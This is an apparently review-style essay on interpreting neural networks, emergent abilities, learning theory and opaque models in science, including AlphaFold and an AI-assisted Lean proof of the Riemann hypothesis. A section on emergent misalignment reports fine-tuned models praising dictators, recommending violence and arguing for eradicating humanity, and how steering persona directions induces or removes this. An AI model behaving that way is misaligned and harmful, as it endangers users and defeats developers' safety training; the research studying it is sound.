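It is often harmless for a system to have more than one correct explanation. An engineer can describe part of the 6502 processor as transistors, as logic gates or as an adder. All three descriptions are true, and each is useful for a different purpose. Anyone who accepts Marr's three levels of analysis should expect a trained network to have several explanations too.

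Méloux and colleagues exclude these cases by calling two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but disagree about the steps or where those steps happen. Even then, some conflicts come from careless wording. In the network with nodes A and B, each node is enough to produce the output, so "A is the mechanism" is false, though a researcher who stopped after the first successful test could easily believe it.

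The mistake matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. Knowing about A is enough to predict the normal output, but removing A will not disable the behaviour. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. When they removed an important attention head, other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect.

Two explanations might also predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network were related in this way, researchers would have little reason to worry about which was true. But they can't assume this before trying experiments for which the two explanations might predict different results.

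### Whether neurons are the right units

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model an explanation should mention. Most recent work uses features from sparse autoencoders, because researchers believed that superposition made individual neurons too hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that the field reached this conclusion too quickly.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neurons in its last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did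 not combine unrelated things.

Cammarata withdraws a well-known example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix jobs could be explained by how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

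In 2023, by contrast, a project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Models and tools have both improved since then, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves. The percentages also depend on how much weak activity the auditor considers and on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict auditor might count as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this, warns against reading too much into a single score, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

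*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an older post on the AI Alignment Forum, supports part of the argument. It describes three ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, a network can keep its features at right angles to one another but not line them up with its neurons. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is therefore weak evidence of superposition. The same distinction limits Cammarata's conclusion, because clear neurons in the MLPs do not rule out superposition in the residual stream.

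Following the random-network studies, auditors could also apply the same procedure to a copy of Qwen with random weights and count how many neurons seem to have one main function. Even a neuron with a clear description may do something else. Some of the 6502's transistors closely tracked the brightness of the screen without directly controlling it. The retrained image network is stronger evidence than the audits because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and the neurons became clearer. To show that neurons are the right units for language models, researchers would also have to use them to predict what the models do.

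### What a good explanation has to do

The checks in these studies imply that an explanation should do more than make sense of the evidence. It should also do better than specific rivals, of which a random network is the easiest to beat. In the case of the pregnant patient, the main rival to "Claude worked out the diagnosis" is "Claude recognised the topic". Researchers could distinguish the two using a text that discusses preeclampsia at length but describes a patient whose symptoms and test results point to something else. A model that only recognises the topic would still suggest asking about visual disturbances.

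Some tests compare a method of explaining models with a simpler tool. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Even people who care only about usefulness, and not about finding the true mechanism, need such a comparison to know whether an explanation has helped.

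An explanation should also predict the results of interventions that were not used to develop it. The explanation of Llama's addition partly meets this standard, since most of its predictions about copied totals were correct. The explanation of modular addition does better, because its formulas could replace most of the network's neurons.

Finally, researchers should report how uncertain they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should also report every explanation that fits the evidence. For the network with nodes A and B, someone who looked only at normal outputs should report that either node is enough and that the network may use both. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and argues that the checks need not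 take much computation. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, because 1/21 is just under 0.05.

Finding the right interventions is the harder part. It is clear that forcing each node separately will show whether an explanation of a two-node network is correct, but a language model may have a backup pathway that becomes active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiment will expose it.

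## Studies of how training produces abilities

Training builds every circuit in a network through a long series of small weight updates, and developers can record each update. They can also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and retrain it with different data or starting weights. Lillicrap and Kording thought the training recipe would be easier to understand than the finished network. But to learn about a particular model this way, researchers have to connect its training to its later abilities, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

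### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. Deep Ganguli and colleagues reported a standard example the same year, the addition of three-digit numbers. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

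Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such a jump can come from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of k digits right with probability p, and its errors in different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

P(whole answer right) = p^k.

For answers with three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit (p) of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The score for whole answers rose faster as the models grew, by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. Over the same intervals, the gains in accuracy per digit shrank from about 19 points per doubling to about 13.

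This calculation is rough, since one missed carry can make two digits wrong. The example also has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, which may be part of why the change looks sudden.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for partly correct sums, its improvement looked much smoother. Berti and colleagues object that answering 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. That is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by the digit, but Schaeffer and colleagues only needed to show that something improves steadily even though the score jumps. A developer who knew what to track could use that steady improvement to predict the jump.

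But scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found some that remained when answers could earn partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the training data. Below a certain share, models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. This threshold also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures.

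A third explanation for sudden jumps in ability is luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On some tasks the runs split into those that learned the task and those that failed, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed ones score 10%, and the chance of success at three sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%. The average score then rises from 26% to 50% to 74%. But a company that trains one model of each size will probably see 10% for the smallest and 90% for the largest, with a jump somewhere between.

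The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so the split is not just a scoring effect. Part of the change was still abrupt, because the split appeared suddenly at a certain model size. A 2025 study by Sun and Wang compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Zhao and colleagues' explanation affects how to read this result, because averaging over many models can hide a jump that each made at a different size.

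Scoring accounts for some of the jumps, especially on tasks with long answers that have to be exactly right, and chance differences between training runs account for others. Researchers still disagree about how predictable the rest are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Gradual change beneath a sudden result

Grokking is a late switch in training from memorising to getting new cases right. Researchers can study it more closely in the network that adds numbers modulo 113 because they know what procedure that network eventually learned. Researchers first noticed grokking by accident after one of them, according to Beckmann and Queloz, left for a vacation without stopping a training run.

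Nanda and colleagues already knew that the finished network adds by using five circles, so they could measure how much of this method was present at each checkpoint. One of their "progress measures" was the loss when they kept only the part of the output that came from the circles. Another was the loss on the training pairs when they removed that part. Removing it does little harm to a network that has only memorised the pairs. Both measures changed gradually, starting long before the network did well on new pairs.

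They divided the training into three stages. The network memorised the pairs, then built the circles while it still relied on memory, and finally lost what it had memorised. The last stage depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions that need only small weights. Suppose that for a new pair, the circles give the right answer a score of 2 but leftover memorisation gives a wrong answer a score of 3. The network gets the sum wrong. If the leftover memorisation shrinks until the wrong answer scores 1, the network gets the sum right, although the circles have not changed.

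In this case, studying the training history explained why the result looked sudden and why the general method replaced the memorised one. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had worked out the circuit, so nobody could have used them to predict the change the first time. Someone training a language model usually doesn't know which circuits to look for.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained from ten random starting points. Abilities appeared abruptly and unpredictably during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task required. Developers could watch for these patterns, but only for tasks where someone has already identified them.

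### What scaling laws predict

A language model's average loss is much easier to predict than its abilities. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, as long as data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the loss L falls with the number of weights N as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α,

where N_c is a constant and α was about 0.076 for their models. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. Developers use them to decide how to divide a budget before they train a large model.

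The law predicts the average loss over all kinds of text, which can hide a large change in one kind. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls from 1.61 to 0.11, but its average loss falls by only 0.0015, which is too little to notice.

A model's loss still gives some indication of its abilities. In 2024 Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and found that scores on several benchmarks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, which was much the same for all three sizes. They found these thresholds by running the benchmarks, not by deriving them from a scaling law. However, Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues found two models that predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

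### The case for a mechanics of learning

Nobody can yet calculate α from the data and the architecture. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory to make this possible eventually. They call the theory "learning mechanics" and see it taking shape in five lines of research.

One line studies networks simple enough to solve exactly. The network with two weights in a row, whose output is b × a × x, is an example. Suppose it has to learn to triple its input. If a and b start out equal and positive and the training steps are very small, their product m changes at the rate

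dm/dt = 2m(3 − m),

in suitable units of time. The change is slow while m is close to 0 and slow again when m is close to 3. Starting from 0.003, m is 0.06 at time 0.5, 0.86 at time 1, 2.67 at time 1.5 and 2.98 at time 2. A smooth rule that a student can solve on paper therefore produces a change that looks abrupt. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger networks of this kind learn the strongest patterns in their data first and the weaker ones later, one after another.

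Other researchers study what happens as networks become infinitely large, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law by imagining infinitely many molecules. Very wide networks can learn in two ways, depending on how developers scale the networks' outputs. In "lazy" learning, the weights and internal features hardly change, but the tiny changes add up to a different output. In "rich" learning, the network develops new features.

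In the third line of research, researchers look for simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are one example, and another concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For the one-weight network with loss (2θ − 6)², the sharpness is 8. Gradient descent overshoots by more each time if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.3, this limit is about 6.7, and the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, moving further each time from the correct value of 3. When a network trains on all its data at once, its sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers can now explain in some detail why it does not keep rising.

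Theorists have also worked out how some training settings should change with a network's size, so that developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Researchers in the last line of work have found similarities between differently trained networks. For instance, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, how similar two networks look inside depends on how researchers compare them.

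These results are good evidence that some properties of training follow general laws, but weaker evidence for a theory of language models, because most of them concern averages or very simple networks. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory will take a long time. They compare their project to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three kinds of research.

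They also describe the main obstacle as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", since researchers can record every weight and gradient. By opacity they mean a lack of access. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is also opaque to people if it has more relevant steps than they can know, so complexity is part of what makes training opaque.

### Whether some opacity will remain

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is hard to understand because of three properties it shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

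One is sensitivity to starting conditions. In a standard example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) is applied ten times, and a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53, while 0.52 leads to almost 1. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl cite studies from 2010 and 2015 in which the method for choosing the initial weights changed the error rate by up to 12 percentage points, or determined whether training worked at all. But a developer can control which method is used. The runs of Zhao and colleagues support the point better, because the successful and failed runs differed only in their random seed.

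The second property is feedback. Each weight's update depends on the slope of the loss, the slope depends on all the other weights, and the update then changes the slope. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why nobody has a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to generalise from experiments, with the usual risks of biased designs and results that nobody can reproduce. But feedback alone does not rule out a formula. In the two-weight network, each weight's update depends on the other weight, and the equation for m still has an exact solution.

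Training is also sensitive to the data, in ways that can be hard to predict. In one experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples can matter too. A network trained to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes performed differently from one trained on the varied shapes throughout.

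Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity "may be irreducible", because removing the three properties would change how networks learn. They suspect that attempts to reduce it may be hopeless unless developers build interpretable systems from the start.

This conflicts less with learning mechanics than it appears to. Simon and colleagues agree that following individual weights in a large model is "all but hopeless". Stein and Raidl accept that a system with feedback can have an exact theory at a coarser level. Ecologists, for example, can write equations for the numbers of hares and lynxes without being able to predict the fate of each hare. Stein and Raidl also suggest looking for the right level of coarse-graining in machine learning.

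Disagreement remains about some of the coarse properties. Stein and Raidl say that researchers do not understand training speed or the behaviour of sharpness, and that choosing settings is largely guesswork. The theory of sharpness and the rule for transferring learning rates are good evidence that researchers can make progress on understanding sharpness and choosing settings.

Neither side has a theory of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, the things that matter most to its users. A description of these abilities and tendencies is far less detailed than the model's weights but much more specific than its average loss.

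### Narrow training with broad effects

A 2025 experiment shows that people can badly misjudge the effects of training even when they know exactly how it was done. Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model that already behaved well, further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For example, the model praised dictators, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

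They also trained a model on the same kind of code in conversations where the user wanted it for a security course. That model mostly stayed well behaved, so the assistant's implied intentions seemed to matter more than the code. The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

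In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

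The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Making a malicious character more active is one way to make insecure code more likely, so it lowers the loss, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions.

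Two results support this explanation. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model's answers to the usual questions showed any misalignment. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. That so few examples were enough makes more sense if the earlier training had strengthened an existing character than if it had taught the model thousands of separate bad answers.

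Nadaf tested whether the mechanism that produces misaligned answers exists before harmful training, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights. Before the harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and found the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking these directions during the training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model's activations, without any harmful training, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

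The model in the blocking experiment also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so it may have learned little from the harmful data, which makes the blocking result less decisive. Nadaf's own models trained on code also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course. They gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

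Other explanations don't involve a character. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes one from Minegishi and colleagues, who attribute the effect to superposition. If the direction for insecure code is not quite at right angles to the directions for other kinds of harm, strengthening the first will also strengthen the others a little. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. This helps explain why training would produce the broad change, and it fits well with the explanation based on a persona feature.

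The effect also varies a great deal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each change as a share of the largest increase possible. The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its score. Qwen's result may reflect a training method that left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions.

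Small details of the data can matter as well. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to confirm that a few good examples quickly repair a misaligned model, but much of the repair depended on the lengths of the answers in the two datasets. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported may have a different cause, but it needs to be checked for the same dependence on answer length.

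Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. The persona account has the best support from interventions, at least for GPT-4o. Both the persona and superposition accounts imply that the outcome depends on what the model contained before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use such a method to decide which questions to check, but it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already thought to score.

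## Scientific claims that rest on opaque models

Biologists plan experiments around protein shapes that neural networks predicted, and mathematicians have proved theorems with help from language models. Nobody can fully explain how either kind of model arrived at its output. Whether this weakens the science depends first on whether a claim is about the world or about the models. A claim about the world that was made with a model's help, such as "this protein has a pocket here", can be well founded even if nobody can fully explain the model. Claims about models, such as "language models can do algebra", often go wrong because they cover far more than anyone has tested.

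### What connects a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that an opaque model can help scientists understand a phenomenon, though scientists often say it can only predict. On Sullivan's account, the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain.

Sullivan begins with a transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coin on a chequerboard to represent households of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three match it (37.5%) and moves if only two do (25%). After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every household would have accepted being heavily outnumbered.

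Schelling moved coins around a board to show how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. Explaining why a real city is segregated also requires evidence about why its residents moved, and researchers gathered some only years later. Tracking each coin, or knowing which programming language someone used for the simulation, would not have helped explain the city's segregation.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists at recognising melanoma. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data.

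The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted which of 78 conditions a patient would develop. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient will develop the disease. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can show that records contain enough information to predict a disease, but not why anyone gets it.

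The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so the link between its accuracy and the theory is very weak, impressive as the accuracy is.

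The comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but much weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Similarly, if three plants get the same small amount of water but different amounts of light, their growth can show that light matters, but not that they had enough water.

### How opacity can hide a missing link

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned a rule that people could read: asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the network because they could not tell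 which other rules of this kind it had learned.

Sullivan could rightly call this a case of link uncertainty, but the researchers discovered the bad link by reading a model. To find it in the network, they would have had to learn what the network relied on, and so understand the network better.

Sullivan compares a network's hidden details to those of a routine for calculating factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A climate scientist whose program needs factorials does not care which of several methods the routine uses, but knows what a factorial is and can check that the routine computes it. Nobody has a comparable description of what Deep Patient computes, so doctors can't tell for which new patients its past accuracy will hold.

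Sullivan accepts that a model would explain very little if people knew only its inputs and outputs, but thinks researchers know more about neural networks than that. They know how training works, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. These maps can reveal that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But each map applies to only one image, and Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods produced similar maps even after the researchers scrambled the network's weights.

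Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks what it would take for a network's prediction to explain an event. The network's work can be written as an argument:

1. The weather at noon had characteristics x.
2. Later weather depends on earlier weather as the function f says.
3. So the weather at six will have characteristics f(x).

In a conventional weather simulation, programmers build the second premise from laws of fluid motion, which also explain many other things. In a network, training produces f. The weights might amount to those laws, or to some other description of causes, but Beisbart argues that scientists usually can't tell. They may have good reason to believe the forecast without having an explanation they can state or use.

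A possible counterexample is a network that Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets in the solar system, from which they recovered Newton's law of gravity. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Vafa and colleagues trained a network without these built-in assumptions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not learn the law.

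So Sullivan is right that scientists can learn from a model without understanding it in detail, as with the mole classifier, provided they have other evidence for the link between the model and what it models. But when that evidence isn't enough, because the patients are unusual or the question is about causes, scientists often need to look inside the model to get more.

### Using a prediction as a lead

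Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists could test the idea without deciding whether dreams are reliable.

The philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks, and Beisbart accepts that their usefulness for discovery is uncontroversial. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 compounds kill a certain bacterium, and that a network picks 100 compounds, of which 5 work. A laboratory that tests only those 100 finds half of the useful compounds with a hundredth of the tests. The evidence that the five compounds work comes from the laboratory, so the network's 95 wrong suggestions and its opacity don't weaken it.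 Opacity is still a drawback, because nobody knows what sort of compound the network tends to miss.

Protein-structure prediction is a harder case because scientists use the same predictions in both ways. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or longer, while AlphaFold's predictions are available for about 200 million proteins.

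In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched remarkably well, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. They also measured how far predicted positions were from those in published structures, in ångströms (Å). A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

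| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error | Share of positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

For comparison, when experimenters crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the positions typically differed by 0.3 Å. The table supports Sullivan's view, because a biologist can use it to judge how far to trust a prediction without learning anything about how AlphaFold works. An error of 1 Å may not matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment.

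According to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, researchers mostly take a model's predictions at face value and build further models on them, and in drug discovery the experiments come much later. The prediction therefore serves as a justification, at least until somebody runs those experiments.

The strength of the link also depends on the question. AlphaFold learned mainly from the structures of proteins that fold successfully. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3's predictions would change when a protein's sequence was damaged. The study replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to be as disruptive as possible, such as large, water-attracting ones in place of small, water-repelling ones. With 40% of the sequence changed, AlphaFold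 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein. With 20% changed, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

Feldman and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with each other and not with experiments, so the true shapes of most of these altered proteins are unknown. Their more telling test used 15 proteins that experiments had shown can switch between folds. When they altered the regions known to cause the switch, AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold. They suggest that it relies on memorised templates and not on the physics of folding. This may be right, but the results were no different for proteins unlike any in the training data, which we would not expect from simple memorisation.

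Biologists may use the same network to predict a natural protein's shape and the effect of a mutation on that protein, but they have much better evidence linking the network to the shape than to the mutation's effect. Feldman and colleagues found this difference without examining AlphaFold's internals, as Sullivan would expect. Still, someone who knew whether AlphaFold computes anything like physical forces could have predicted the result before any drug designer relied on the network.

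### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In mathematics, people can be nearly certain that a result is true without understanding why. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that a function closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers equals zero only at certain well-understood points and on one particular line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

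A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts certified the proof after checking that the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it, that the code compiles without errors, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

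Claude's opacity does not affect this result. Claude helped to find the proof, but the proof itself justifies the result, and it would be just as good if Alpöge had found it another way. The equivalent of link uncertainty here is the risk that the Lean statement does not mean what people think it means. Experts could check this by reading the statement, which is short even though the proof is enormous.

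But people have not learned from the proof why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said such a version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. He added that most of the argument was probably unnecessary.

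De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. Mathematicians value proofs partly because, in principle, anyone can check one without trusting somebody else. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 197 days. People can instead run the checking programs on their own computers, as dozens have done, but then they have to trust the programs.

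The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, and more reliably than a long human proof usually could, since journals sometimes publish mistakes. But De Toffoli and Duede rightly point out that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Someone who understands a proof can usually say which assumptions it needs and whether the same idea would work on another problem. Woodward and de Regt associate these abilities with understanding, and so far nobody has them for this proof.

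Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists. Some mathematicians objected that no person could check all the cases by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version that a proof-checking program could verify from start to finish, which made the theorem more certain but didn't make it easier to understand why it is true.

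Appel and Haken knew the strategy of their proof and could explain it in a lecture. They left only the long list of cases to the computer. Mathematicians are still trying to find the strategy of the Riemann proof. They may well succeed, because the entire argument is available and they can ask AI systems to help simplify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) reported that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement about the same function. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding better proofs of them.

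### Believing that one understands

Buzzard knows that he does not yet understand the Riemann proof. In *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned about scientists who do not notice such gaps. They described three illusions that AI tools could encourage. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. And they may think the tool is objective, although it reflects its makers' choices and the data they used.

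Older experiments provide evidence for the first illusion. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to write out how the devices worked. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that people who had looked up explanations online then rated themselves as better able to answer unrelated questions without the internet. These experiments make Messeri and Crockett's warning plausible, but they did not test scientists who use AI.

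In a later study that bears on the second illusion, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers. They reported in 2026 that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This would be expected if scientists favour questions with plenty of data. But AI may have spread first in fields that were already narrowing, and Hao and colleagues did not examine whether the scientists believed they were covering everything.

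The danger of mistaking a result for an insight seems greater with AlphaFold than with the Riemann proof. The proof is 17 million lines of code, whereas a predicted protein structure looks just like one from an experiment, with every atom in place. Given Rozenblit and Keil's result, scientists could take the simple precaution of writing down why they think a prediction holds before building on it.

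### When "language models do X" says too much

Claims about models themselves have a different weakness. Researchers typically test a few models on one set of questions and then write that "language models" can or cannot do something. One well-documented case, such as the Riemann proof, is enough to show that a language model can do something, even if the company later withdraws the model. But a claim about what language models generally do needs evidence from a varied sample of them.

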